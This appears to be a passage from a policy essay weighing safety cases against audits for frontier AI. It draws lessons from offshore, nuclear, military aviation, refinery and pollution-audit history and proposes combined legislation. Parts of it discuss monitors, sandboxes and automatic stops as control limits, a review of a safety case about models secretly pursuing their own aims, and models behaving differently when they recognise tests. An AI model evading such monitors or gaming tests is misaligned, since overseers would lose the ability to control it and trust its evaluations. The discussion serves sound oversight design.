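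A safety case for a training run is also difficult because the model it describes doesn't exist yet. The developer can test the current version but has to predict what the run will produce. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to study how models behaved and to check its safeguards. Results from smaller runs are useful, but they can't show for certain what a larger run will do because, according to OpenAI, new complexity appears as models become more capable. The developer could limit how far ahead it has to predict by approving only part of the run, testing the model at an agreed checkpoint, and using the results to write the next part of the safety case.

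## What happened when other industries used safety cases and audits?

People who propose safety cases for AI usually cite industries that already use them. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Buhl and colleagues attribute their later spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which made people doubt that following design rules was enough. Audits are older. Both have sometimes failed badly, and their failures are much better documented than their successes.

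### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve. The metal plate covering the gap wasn't tight, so gas escaped and exploded. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms then fed the fire. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers.

The platform had a permit system through which each shift should have learned which equipment was out of use. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in his 1990 report that staff often didn't follow it. Senior managers had heard no complaints, so they assumed the system worked. A government inspector had visited the month before the fire and hadn't noticed the problem. Cullen thought such inspections were too superficial to test safety well.

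According to guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, his central recommendation was that every offshore operator or owner should have to write a safety case and submit it for acceptance. HSE also took over responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy.

The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. For a new production platform, the operator first sends the regulator a description of the design, early enough that the design can take account of any comments. The operator then submits the full safety case at least six months before operation begins, unless the regulator allows less time. The safety case has to show that the operator's management system is adequate and that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed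 the risks and chosen suitable controls. It is an offence to operate the platform before the regulator accepts the case.

Acceptance also makes the operator's promises binding. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, the first version of the regime, required operators to follow the health and safety procedures described in an accepted case. Operators had a defence if following a procedure would have been more dangerous and they had no time to revise the case. An operator that wants to make a material change must get the revised case accepted first so, unlike a frontier developer, it can't rewrite an inconvenient promise on its own.

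Under a separate part of the regime, the operator must list the parts of the installation, including computer programs, whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent one. An independent verifier comments on the list, then examines and tests the equipment and reports what needs fixing. The operator must act on the reports and record what it did, along with any reservations the verifier expressed. Nobody may verify anything they have been responsible for.

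The operator still chooses the verifier. According to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, enforcement guidance on an earlier version of the rules, the verifier has no legal duties of its own, although inspectors can examine its work. The operator keeps the duty to run an effective scheme. This prevents the two from blaming each other, but it means a careless verifier faces little legal risk.

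Accepted safety cases and verifiers didn't keep all the equipment in good repair. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found that many had serious weaknesses in how they maintained safety-critical equipment, even though the operators had held accepted safety cases for about a decade. The regime worked in one sense, because inspectors knew which equipment mattered and what its owners had promised.

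### Limits that a nuclear inspector can enforce

British nuclear licensing ties the safety case more closely to daily operations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches the same 36 conditions to every site licence. Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to use it to identify the limits within which the operation is safe. The licensee must stay within those limits, which are called operating rules. An inspector who finds a reactor outside its limits doesn't have to prove that it was about to cause an accident.

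Condition 22 requires the licensee to sort proposed modifications by how much they matter for safety. ONR can require the licensee to get its consent before starting an important modification or moving from one stage of it to the next. The licensee can make minor changes without ONR's consent.

For example, the graphite bricks in the reactor cores at Scotland's Hunterston B power station crack with age, and too many cracks could distort the channels that the control rods must enter to shut a reactor down. For one of the station's two reactors, the safety case in force in 2018 allowed 350 cracks of a particular kind. That year's inspection suggested there were about 370. The reactor, already shut for the inspection, stayed shut while its operator, EDF, gathered more evidence and wrote a new safety case for a higher limit. ONR allowed it to restart in August 2020, but only for a limited period.

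EDF did get its limit raised, but it had to persuade a regulator that had its own graphite specialists, and it lost more than two years of electricity sales from that reactor in the meantime. The original limit also included a margin, so 370 cracks didn't mean that the reactor was about to fail. A limit set well before the danger point gives people time to argue about whether to change it.

### Nimrod

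On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the safety case was the best chance in decades to find them.

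BAE Systems, successor to the companies that built the aircraft, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fatal one, was in both groups. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job and didn't disclose how much remained. A team at the Ministry of Defence then dealt with the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

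QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, should have caught this. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team hadn't read them carefully. Almost everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

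In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed. The mechanics who saw the fuel leaks had no part in writing it. He also listed faults common to military safety cases, such as giving trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones and describing old aircraft as they were designed rather than as they now were.

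Audits didn't fix these faults because they usually examined how a company had produced its case, not whether the case was right. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who had made the same complaint years earlier, at Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. The inspector said auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

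Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted the military to write its own, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. According to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and created an independent airworthiness authority. The new name didn't last, and *MASSC Issue 3*, a military manual, still calls them safety cases, but it has a chapter on their pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod example.

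### Do safety cases encourage people to look for the wrong evidence?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to discount evidence that doesn't fit. A well-drawn diagram of claims and evidence doesn't prevent this. She would rather have engineers try to show how the system could cause harm. She also found very little careful evaluation of whether safety cases work.

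Leveson has often praised a different approach, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. SUBSAFE covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. It requires objective evidence for each critical part, such as a weld inspection or a test of the metal. Auditors check both the boats and the organisations that build and maintain them. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

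This is probably the best safety record anyone can cite for an audit-based programme. However, SUBSAFE has advantages few regulators share. It addresses one well-understood hazard, and the Navy owns the submarines and can keep them in port. Steel and welding have also improved since 1963.

Defenders of safety cases reply that Leveson is describing bad ones. A proper case includes the search for hazards that she wants, and British offshore law explicitly requires it. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose advice Haddon-Cave endorsed, recommend arguing that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe, and stating where it still needs work. Kelly also warns against the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers explain away a defect because redesign would cost too much. He thinks organisations too often lack people who are good at challenging an argument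 rather than writing one.

Bias isn't peculiar to safety cases. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" would probably have written a complacent hazard analysis too, and they could have failed an audit just as badly. But an operator that can't start work until somebody accepts its argument has a strong financial reason to find the argument convincing. Telling engineers to be open-minded won't remove that reason. A reviewer who reads the evidence and has something to gain from finding faults could counter it, but QinetiQ met neither condition.

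### Fourteen duties and a refinery fire

The United States took a different approach to chemical plants and refineries. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted its process safety management standard, which has 14 elements and applies to sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Employers must analyse the hazards of each process and revisit the analysis at least every five years, write operating procedures, train workers, maintain equipment, control changes, and investigate incidents. They don't send the analysis to a regulator for acceptance.

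One element is a compliance audit, required at least every three years. The employer must certify that its procedures are adequate and that staff follow them. It must also respond to each finding and record when it has corrected the fault. At least one member of the audit team must know the process, but nobody on the team has to be independent of the company. The audit formally covers adequacy as well as compliance, but the employer judges both.

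An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, examined BP's American refineries and found that the company's audits focused on whether it had the management systems the law required, and much less on whether those systems made the plants safe.

On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The leaking fluid formed a flammable cloud that engulfed 19 employees, all of whom escaped before or just after it caught fire. About 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents but can't fine anyone, found that Chevron's own specialists had years earlier recommended inspecting every section of this kind of pipe, but Chevron had not done so on the pipe that failed. Chevron had also failed to identify the corrosion mechanism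 in its formal hazard analysis of the unit.

The board blamed the regulations as well as Chevron. The American standard required employers to carry out a hazard analysis, but not to show that their safeguards would work or that they had reduced the risk as far as practicable. No one outside the company routinely reviewed the analysis. The state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, made three planned inspections of the refinery between 2006 and the fire. The inspections took about 150 inspector hours in total and led to no citations.

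In December 2013, the board's staff therefore proposed that California adopt a safety case regime for refineries, with a regulator competent to challenge each case. In January 2014, the board voted two to one to postpone a decision. Some members wanted better evidence that such regimes work and doubted that California could find enough skilled regulators.

A safety case might have prevented the Richmond fire. Chevron would have had to explain why its old pipes were safe to run, and a regulator who knew about refinery corrosion would probably have asked for measurements. But the Nimrod's safety case listed the hazard that proved fatal. In both accidents, somebody had recognised the danger years before and the organisation hadn't acted. A safety case gives a regulator a good opportunity to insist on action, provided the regulator reads it and knows enough to object.

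California instead chose stronger duties for refineries. Its rules, in force since October 2017, require companies to study how each process can corrode or otherwise damage its equipment. Companies must also consider eliminating a hazard before relying on alarms or procedures, and must give workers the authority to stop unsafe work. A fee on refineries pays for more inspectors. Companies still audit themselves every three years, and a refinery can operate without the state first accepting its safety argument.

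The Richmond fire suggests that the new duties address real gaps, since they require the kind of damage mechanism study that was missing there. Nobody has shown how much the duties reduce accidents. Refineries in Martinez and El Segundo had large fires in 2025, so the duties don't prevent every accident, but there might have been more under the old rules.

### What happens when somebody else pays the auditor?

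The best evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its pollution regulator required many plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

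They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned 233 of them at random to the new system. The others carried on as before. For plants in the new system:

- the researchers picked the auditor at random, so the plant had no choice;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- technicians returned to a random sample of plants shortly afterwards and took the same measurements again, which the researchers called back-checks;
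- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. If all the reported violations were genuine, the auditors had missed almost nine out of ten violations. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Fabricating such a reading saves the auditor the cost of visiting the chimney and satisfies the client.

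Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Plants under that system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, a moderate improvement that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. An honest report put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations.

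Because the researchers chose at random which plants used the new system, the difference almost certainly came from that system. However, they tested its parts together, so the main result doesn't show how much of the difference came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or back-checking their work. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest part might see less improvement.

In a study published in 2018, the same researchers tested extra government inspections in Gujarat. Roughly doubling the number of inspections hardly reduced average emissions. Inspectors were already using their own judgement to visit the plants they most suspected, so the extra visits, which the researchers assigned at random, mostly went to plants with less serious violations. More inspections don't help much if they target the wrong plants or if no one acts on the findings.

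### Inspecting the auditors of public companies

Auditors of American public companies work under much closer supervision than Gujarat's did, although their clients still pay them. Every year, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit more than 100 such companies, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors read the working papers from some of a firm's audits and look for cases where the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence.

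Inspectors found that auditors hadn't done enough to justify their conclusions in 46% of the financial audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rates for the four largest firms were lower, at 26% and 20%. These failures occurred even though accountants have shared standards, long training and more than a century of practice.

Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower than these figures. A deficiency means that the auditor couldn't have known the company's accounts were right, not that they were wrong. But readers want that assurance from an audit opinion, and they couldn't have spotted these deficiencies because a poorly supported opinion uses the same wording as a well-supported one.

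There is some evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work. In a 2016 paper, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect audit firms and others in countries that refused. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive the coming year and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it agrees with what happened in Gujarat.

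If AI auditors' record resembles that of accountants, the body that Brundage and colleagues propose for inspecting AI auditors would find many problems in its first few years, which would be a reason to have it rather than a sign that it had failed.

### Have safety cases reduced accidents?

Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the safety case rules took effect in 1993. Supporters often mention this, and it is encouraging. But disasters of that size were rare before 1993 as well. Suppose the old rules would have allowed one every 25 years on average. The chance of getting through the next 33 years without one, purely by luck, would be

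$$e^{-33/25} \approx 0.27.$$

A quiet period that long would therefore be fairly likely even if the new rules had achieved nothing.

Deaths from ordinary offshore accidents are frequent enough to show a clearer trend, and they have fallen. But many other things changed at about the same time. From 1989 the government required emergency valves on the pipelines connecting platforms, which could have cut off the gas feeding the Piper Alpha fire. A new regulator took over. Companies improved their permit systems after seeing what had happened to Occidental, which ran Piper Alpha. Later, there was less offshore construction work, and more installations operated without a permanent crew. No one has convincingly separated the effect of the safety case from these other changes, and no country has tested safety cases by assigning them to platforms at random.

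Buhl and colleagues support using safety cases for AI but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works. They cite research showing that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Practitioners know things that accident statistics can't show, such as whether writing a case led them to change a design. But many of them make their living from safety cases, and in 2005 the people who produced the Nimrod safety case would presumably have said it was effective.

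There is good evidence about what ruins a safety case, though nobody can say how many accidents the good ones have prevented. An inquiry with access to witnesses and documents can show how a particular safety case went wrong, and the same faults appear in railways, military aviation and the accounts of engineers who like the method. They include safety cases written by outsiders, reviewers who don't read them, and operators who never see them.

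The evidence on audits is stronger but narrower. The Gujarat study shows that changing how auditors get their work and pay can make them more honest, and that honest reports can change what companies do. But those auditors measured routine pollution, and a technician can repeat that kind of measurement with the same instrument. The study provides little evidence on whether audits prevent rare disasters, and the American refinery cases suggest that a company can audit itself regularly and still have one.

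### What carries over to AI

Nuclear operating rules are probably the easiest idea to borrow. A safety case for a training run might depend on a sandbox with no live internet connection, a monitor that covers every job, and an automatic stop that works. A regulator could make each of these an operating limit. Running without the monitor would then be a breach even if no agent misbehaved, and the developer would need permission to relax any of the limits.

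An independent verifier like the one used offshore would be useful for AI too. The automatic stop that failed at OpenAI in September 2026 is a good example of safety-critical equipment. A verifier could have tested it before the run and at intervals afterwards, without judging whether the whole safety case was sound. The sandbox, the monitors and the access controls on model weights would also count as safety-critical equipment.

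The offshore timetable would suit frontier AI poorly. An offshore operator can submit a case six months before starting up a platform that will run for decades. If frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, a six-month wait for each would mean submitting the next case before the regulator had decided on the last. The 2015 regulations allow a single case to cover several installations if the regulator agrees, and an AI regulator might similarly accept one case for a family of models, within stated limits on their abilities and access. A model that exceeded those limits would need a new case and might have to wait. Developers would find this expensive, but the delay would affect the models whose risks are least familiar.

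Engineers can also predict how pumps and pipes will behave much better than anyone can predict a frontier model, which may behave differently when it recognises a test. An AI safety case that copied the format of a nuclear one would look just as rigorous without the same science behind it, and reviewers used to the format could easily miss the difference.

A clean safety record can mislead in any industry. Because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, people believed a careful review was unnecessary, even though the hot pipe and the fuel had been close together for most of that time. Frontier models have been on sale for only a few years, and their abilities change with every release, so their record is even weaker evidence about the next model.

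The reforms tested in Gujarat would suit compliance audits of AI developers. A regulator could assign the auditors, pay them from a levy and send a second team to repeat part of the work. There are too few qualified teams for a proper lottery, but if the regulator chose from even three, the developer couldn't pick the most lenient. These back-checks work well for questions with a definite answer, such as whether staff completed a test before release or whether a monitor was running on a given night. They can't work as well for adequacy reviews, because there is no known correct answer to compare with the reviewer's opinion. Two reviewers might agree because both are right, or because both find the developer's argument persuasive.

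Each of these regimes also needed a capable regulator. ONR could question EDF's claims about cracked graphite because it employed people who understood them. The state had spent an average of less than 25 hours a year on planned inspections of the Richmond refinery, one of its largest. A government that requires safety cases from AI developers without hiring people who can find fault with them would repeat the failure of the Nimrod safety case, which several organisations signed although almost nobody had read it.

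## Which instrument does which job better, and can they be combined?

Buhl and colleagues make the most detailed comparison in favour of safety cases for frontier AI, but the comparison is with specific rules rather than audits. Under such rules, a regulator decides which tests and safeguards every developer must use. An auditor can check compliance with these rules, but can also check a developer against its own safety framework, as in Illinois. How much of the comparison applies to audits therefore depends on who wrote the criteria the auditor uses.

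An audit against rules written by a regulator has most of the weaknesses of the rules themselves. Rules go out of date and give developers no reason to do better than the text requires, and the regulator has to choose the safety practices although it knows less than the developers. An audit against a developer's own framework avoids the last problem because the developer chooses the practices, but it also lets the developer set the standard it is judged by.

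If the criteria are precise, audits in either form keep two advantages of rules. Different officials apply the criteria consistently, and a company can tell in advance whether it complies. Outsiders can also scrutinise rules, which are public and fairly short, but audits mostly lose this third advantage because they rest on evidence that outsiders rarely see.

Buhl and colleagues leave open three points that also matter for audits. Rules have loopholes, but a lenient reviewer may accept a weak safety case. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of a rule than the review of a safety case, but a review that depends on judgement makes favouritism easier. Rules may cost the state more to write and update, and safety cases more to check.

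| Point | Compliance audit | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Did the developer do what the criteria require? | Is this system safe enough for this use? |
| Who sets the standard | A legislature, a regulator or the developer | Preferably a regulator sets the acceptable risk, and the developer chooses how to stay below it |
| Burden of proof | The auditor needs evidence for the opinion | The developer must show that the system is safe enough |
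| Fit with new kinds of system | Poor until somebody updates the criteria | Better, if anyone knows how to support the new argument |
| Room for gaming | Easy criteria, a narrow scope or a friendly auditor | Missing evidence, persuasive prose or a friendly reviewer |
| Legal certainty | High if the criteria are precise | Low until the regulator explains what it will accept |
| Cost | Depends on how deeply the auditor checks | Research, writing and review for each system, then upkeep |
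| Expertise the state needs | Enough to write criteria and supervise auditors | Enough to find fault with an unfamiliar argument |
| Openness to the public | People can read the opinion but seldom the evidence | People can follow the reasoning if the developer publishes it |

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose a developer has lost a week of monitoring logs. An auditor could note the gap and still give a favourable opinion on everything else. A safety case claiming that the monitor covered every job would have no evidence for that week, so the developer would have to fix the argument or withdraw its conclusion.

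### Two ways to go wrong

The developer in the running example still wants to start using its vulnerability-finding model internally in a week and release it in a month. The developer could make an honest mistake or act dishonestly.

In the honest version, the safety team believes staff will use the model only on a closed network, but an engineer elsewhere in the company has connected it to the system that sends software updates to customers and hasn't thought to tell anyone.

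In the dishonest version, a second team of testers gets a much higher cyber score than the first. A manager who wants to keep the release date leaves the second score out of every document.

### Should developers have to justify their choices?

The argument for safety cases has three premises:

1. Nobody can yet list the measures that would make a frontier model safe enough.
2. The developer knows more about its model than anyone else does.
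3. Whoever creates a severe risk for other people should have to justify it.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that the developer should choose the measures and then defend its choice.

The honest mistake supports the first premise. A regulator's list might include capability tests, a filter and a monitor, and the developer could have all three even though its model was connected to the update system. In a safety case, the developer would have to describe what the model can reach, and a reviewer could ask how the developer knows.

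An outside review of a real safety case found gaps of this kind. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, couldn't tell which tools the argument covered, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

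The reviewers also disputed a central assumption, that a model could do severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. The crash required only a failure of ordinary checks and a privileged route to the computers, and the model in the example has such a route.

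This is good evidence that a written argument helps outsiders find mistakes, but weaker evidence that writing one helps the developer find them, since Google DeepMind's own team had left these gaps. The reviewers weren't sure whether the company had used the document to decide anything or meant it as research, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision.

Concealment shows that the first premise is too broad. Nobody can list everything that would make a model safe, but some requirements clearly belong on any list, such as keeping a record of every test run. That requirement would give an auditor a way to find the missing score.

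The second premise is true of the company but not always of the people who write its safety case. In the honest version, the engineer knew about the connection and the safety team didn't. In the dishonest version, the manager's superior knowledge makes the deception possible. The premise is a good reason for developers to write the argument, but it gives others little reason to believe it.

The third premise holds in both versions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies it to frontier AI. It would have governments decide how much harm is tolerable and developers demonstrate safety. European regulators had already made a similar change in other industries. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes a shift from complying with codes to requiring developers and operators to argue that their systems are safe. Putting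 the burden of proof on developers also helps against the dishonest manager, because anyone who signs a safety case with a score missing has signed something false, although someone still has to discover the omission.

So the argument needs a fourth premise, that someone outside the company can tell a good safety case from a bad one. People who prefer audits tend to doubt it.

### Should outsiders stick to checking facts?

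Their argument also has three premises:

1. Developers have reasons to persuade themselves that their models are safe.
2. Regulators can't reliably judge novel technical arguments.
3. Outsiders can reliably check facts against fixed criteria.

The first premise fits both versions. The safety team never looked for a connection to the update system because it believed the network was closed, and the manager may sincerely think the second score was a fluke. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

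Peter Wilkinson, who worked on the British offshore regime after Piper Alpha, agrees with Nancy Leveson that bias is a danger but does not accept her conclusion. He replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that bias is the reason Britain and Australia insist on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He is right that the remedy for bias is a hostile reader more than a different document, because a developer that writes its own framework can be just as biased about which promises to make.

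The second premise is too strong. Asking what a model is connected to requires no new science. Barrett and colleagues were six part-time reviewers with little help from Google DeepMind, and some had never worked on a safety case before, yet they found important gaps. Finding a flaw in an argument is much easier than being sure there are none, so a regulator may be able to reject bad safety cases long before it can be confident about the ones it accepts. In the dishonest version, though, even an excellent regulator might be fooled, because the argument could be sound apart from the missing score.

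The third premise is the strongest. An auditor who compares the cluster's list of jobs with the test reports will find the second team's runs, unless the testers worked on other machines, in which case the auditor would need to interview them. But the same auditor could easily miss the honest mistake. The developer ran the tests in its framework on time, so if the framework doesn't mention the update system, the auditor will report no problems. The argument for audits therefore needs a fourth premise, that the criteria cover what matters, and for a new kind of model they often won't.

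### Who prefers which?

Most of the disagreement is about whether reviewers, especially government reviewers, can do the job. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for the highest-risk systems but warn decision-makers not to rely on them too heavily until reviewers have enough expertise. They would also let regulators turn the best practices in safety cases into rules for later models of similar ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to turning safety cases into fixed standards, since much of their value comes from fitting a particular system. The two positions are compatible if the rules apply only to well-understood models behind the frontier.

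*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) takes a stricter position. It imagines a single national or international project whose technical teams would have to convince the board before passing each of a list of thresholds. If they couldn't, the project would stop there, even if only because nobody yet knew how to make such an argument. This requirement is easier to impose on one project than on several competing companies.

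Brundage and colleagues prefer outside audits to companies "checking their own homework", partly because audits don't depend entirely on governments having the necessary skill and speed. They want auditors to compare a company's practices with the best in the industry as well as check compliance. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, is more worried about the power of the state. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks are too varied for one licensing agency, which would also face pressure from lobbies on both sides and hold too much power. He would have private bodies do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

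The White House accord of September 2026 also favours audits, but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test. Without such standards, an audit loses its main advantage over a safety case.

Wilkinson thinks the choice between fixed rules and broad goals is partly false, since Lord Cullen recommended both after Piper Alpha and Britain adopted both. According to Wilkinson, the US Navy's submarine programme, which Leveson admires, could rely on fixed requirements because one organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, whereas many companies run offshore platforms that differ greatly. Frontier AI is between these cases, with few developers but models that keep changing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes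 so fast.

Barrett and colleagues give the best technical reason to combine safety cases and audits. They objected, among other things, that Google DeepMind's argument relied only on tests of the product. Aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about how an organisation works, and much of that evidence is the kind auditors collect.

### A combined design

In a combined system, the developer would write the safety case and an independent reviewer would look for flaws in it. The developer would then turn the assumptions that held up under review into operating limits, like those for a British nuclear reactor. Auditors would check that the developer stayed within these limits. If the developer exceeded one, the part of the safety case that depended on it would no longer count.

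For the model in the example, some of the limits might look like this:

| Assumption | Operating limit | How an auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach customers' systems | No connection to any address outside an approved list | Compare network logs with the list, then try to connect |
| Staff would stop a runaway agent in time | Every critical alert stops the job within 30 minutes | Run a drill at night |
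| A second AI blocks most dangerous answers | It blocks at least 90% of them in a weekly test | Repeat the test with new requests |
| Attackers can't keep trying | The company closes an account after five attempts to get help with an attack | Open test accounts and count |

The reviewer should judge the argument at the limits, because the developer may legally operate there. The earlier figure of about 2% for an attacker with five attempts assumed that the model answers 8.5% of dangerous requests and that the second AI blocks 95% of those answers. If it blocks only 90%, the chance of success is

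$$1 - (1 - 0.085 \times 0.10)^5 \approx 0.042,$$

or about 4%. A developer that wants the looser limit should have to defend the higher figure.

Some assumptions can't become limits because nobody can measure them, such as whether a list of threats is complete or whether good behaviour in tests will continue in real use. The reviewer has to judge these, and the developer should state what evidence would prove them wrong. Barrett and colleagues want this because inability arguments depend on a model lacking certain abilities, and developers are deliberately improving some of those abilities to make the product more useful.

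In the honest version of the example, the reviewer would ask for a map of the model's connections. If the map was wrong, an auditor who tried to connect would probably find the update system. In the dishonest version, the auditor would compare the test runs in the safety case with those on the cluster. The design could still fail if several people agreed to hide the second score and kept it off the company's machines, and then it would probably take a whistleblower to reveal it.

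A legislature could write the design into law roughly as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

> (1) Before any employee uses a covered model for work other than testing it, and again before anyone outside the company gets access, the developer must give the regulator a safety case signed by the chief executive. The safety case must state which harms it covers, how much risk remains, everything the model can reach, and the result of every test run that bears on those harms. (2) The regulator must choose a reviewer with no financial tie to the developer and pay the reviewer from a levy on all developers. The reviewer must try to show that the safety case is wrong, and may question staff and test the model. The developer must answer every objection in writing. (3) For each assumption the developer can measure, the safety case must set an operating limit, a method of measurement and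 a named person responsible. The developer may tighten a limit at any time, but may loosen one only after the reviewer has examined the change and the regulator has agreed. (4) An auditor who took no part in the review must check every limit at least every three months, with access to live systems and with some checks unannounced. If the developer goes outside a limit, it must immediately stop any activity that depended on that limit and tell the regulator within 24 hours. It may restart only when the reviewer has confirmed in writing that the safety case holds again.

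The central payment and outside selection in the second clause come from the Gujarat experiment. The fourth clause uses a different auditor because a reviewer who has accepted an assumption may be reluctant to find that it was wrong.

The fourth clause also stops only the activity that depended on the limit. If the second AI's blocking rate fell to 85%, the developer would have to switch off help with cybersecurity, but people could still use the model to write letters. If a breach stopped every activity, even a small one would threaten the whole product, giving staff a strong reason to hide it.

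### Is it enough to submit the safety case?

The first clause requires the developer to submit a safety case, but not to wait for anyone to accept it. A legislature could require approval by adding that access may not begin until the regulator has accepted the safety case in writing.

Buhl and colleagues describe requiring developers to submit safety cases, without giving regulators the power to block a release, as a way for regulators to learn. Officials would see how the best developers manage risk, practise reviewing safety cases, and gain stronger powers later if the evidence supports them. A court could also use the safety case afterwards to decide whether the developer had been negligent. But none of this would stop a dangerous release. The developer in the example could submit its safety case on Friday and release the model on Monday, and the reviewer might find the flaw a month later.

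Approval could stop the release, but only if officials know what they are willing to approve. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, Ball argues that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become compulsory approval in practice. By his account, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and appeared to have got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission, and he expected every request to be refused until a standard existed. Ball's employer had a direct interest in the outcome, but his point about criteria would apply to any regulator.

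Time is the other difficulty. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review. Six people working full-time could do that in just under three weeks, if the work divided neatly. The developer in the example would then have about ten days before the planned release to answer objections and fix problems. It could not start internal use in a week unless the review began while the model was still in training.

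The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. An understaffed regulator will let unreviewed models through if the default is approval and block them if the default is refusal. Refusal is safer for the most dangerous models, but a government that chooses it has a duty to hire enough reviewers.

Some proposals would require approval much earlier. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that developers make a safety case for a model's release before they begin developing it. At that point nobody can test the model, so the safety case could cover little beyond the developer's plans. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* acknowledges that a watertight safety case for a very advanced model may be impossible before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more gradual. Developers would first notify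 the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is safe enough, and eventually might need approval, as companies do for rocket launches.

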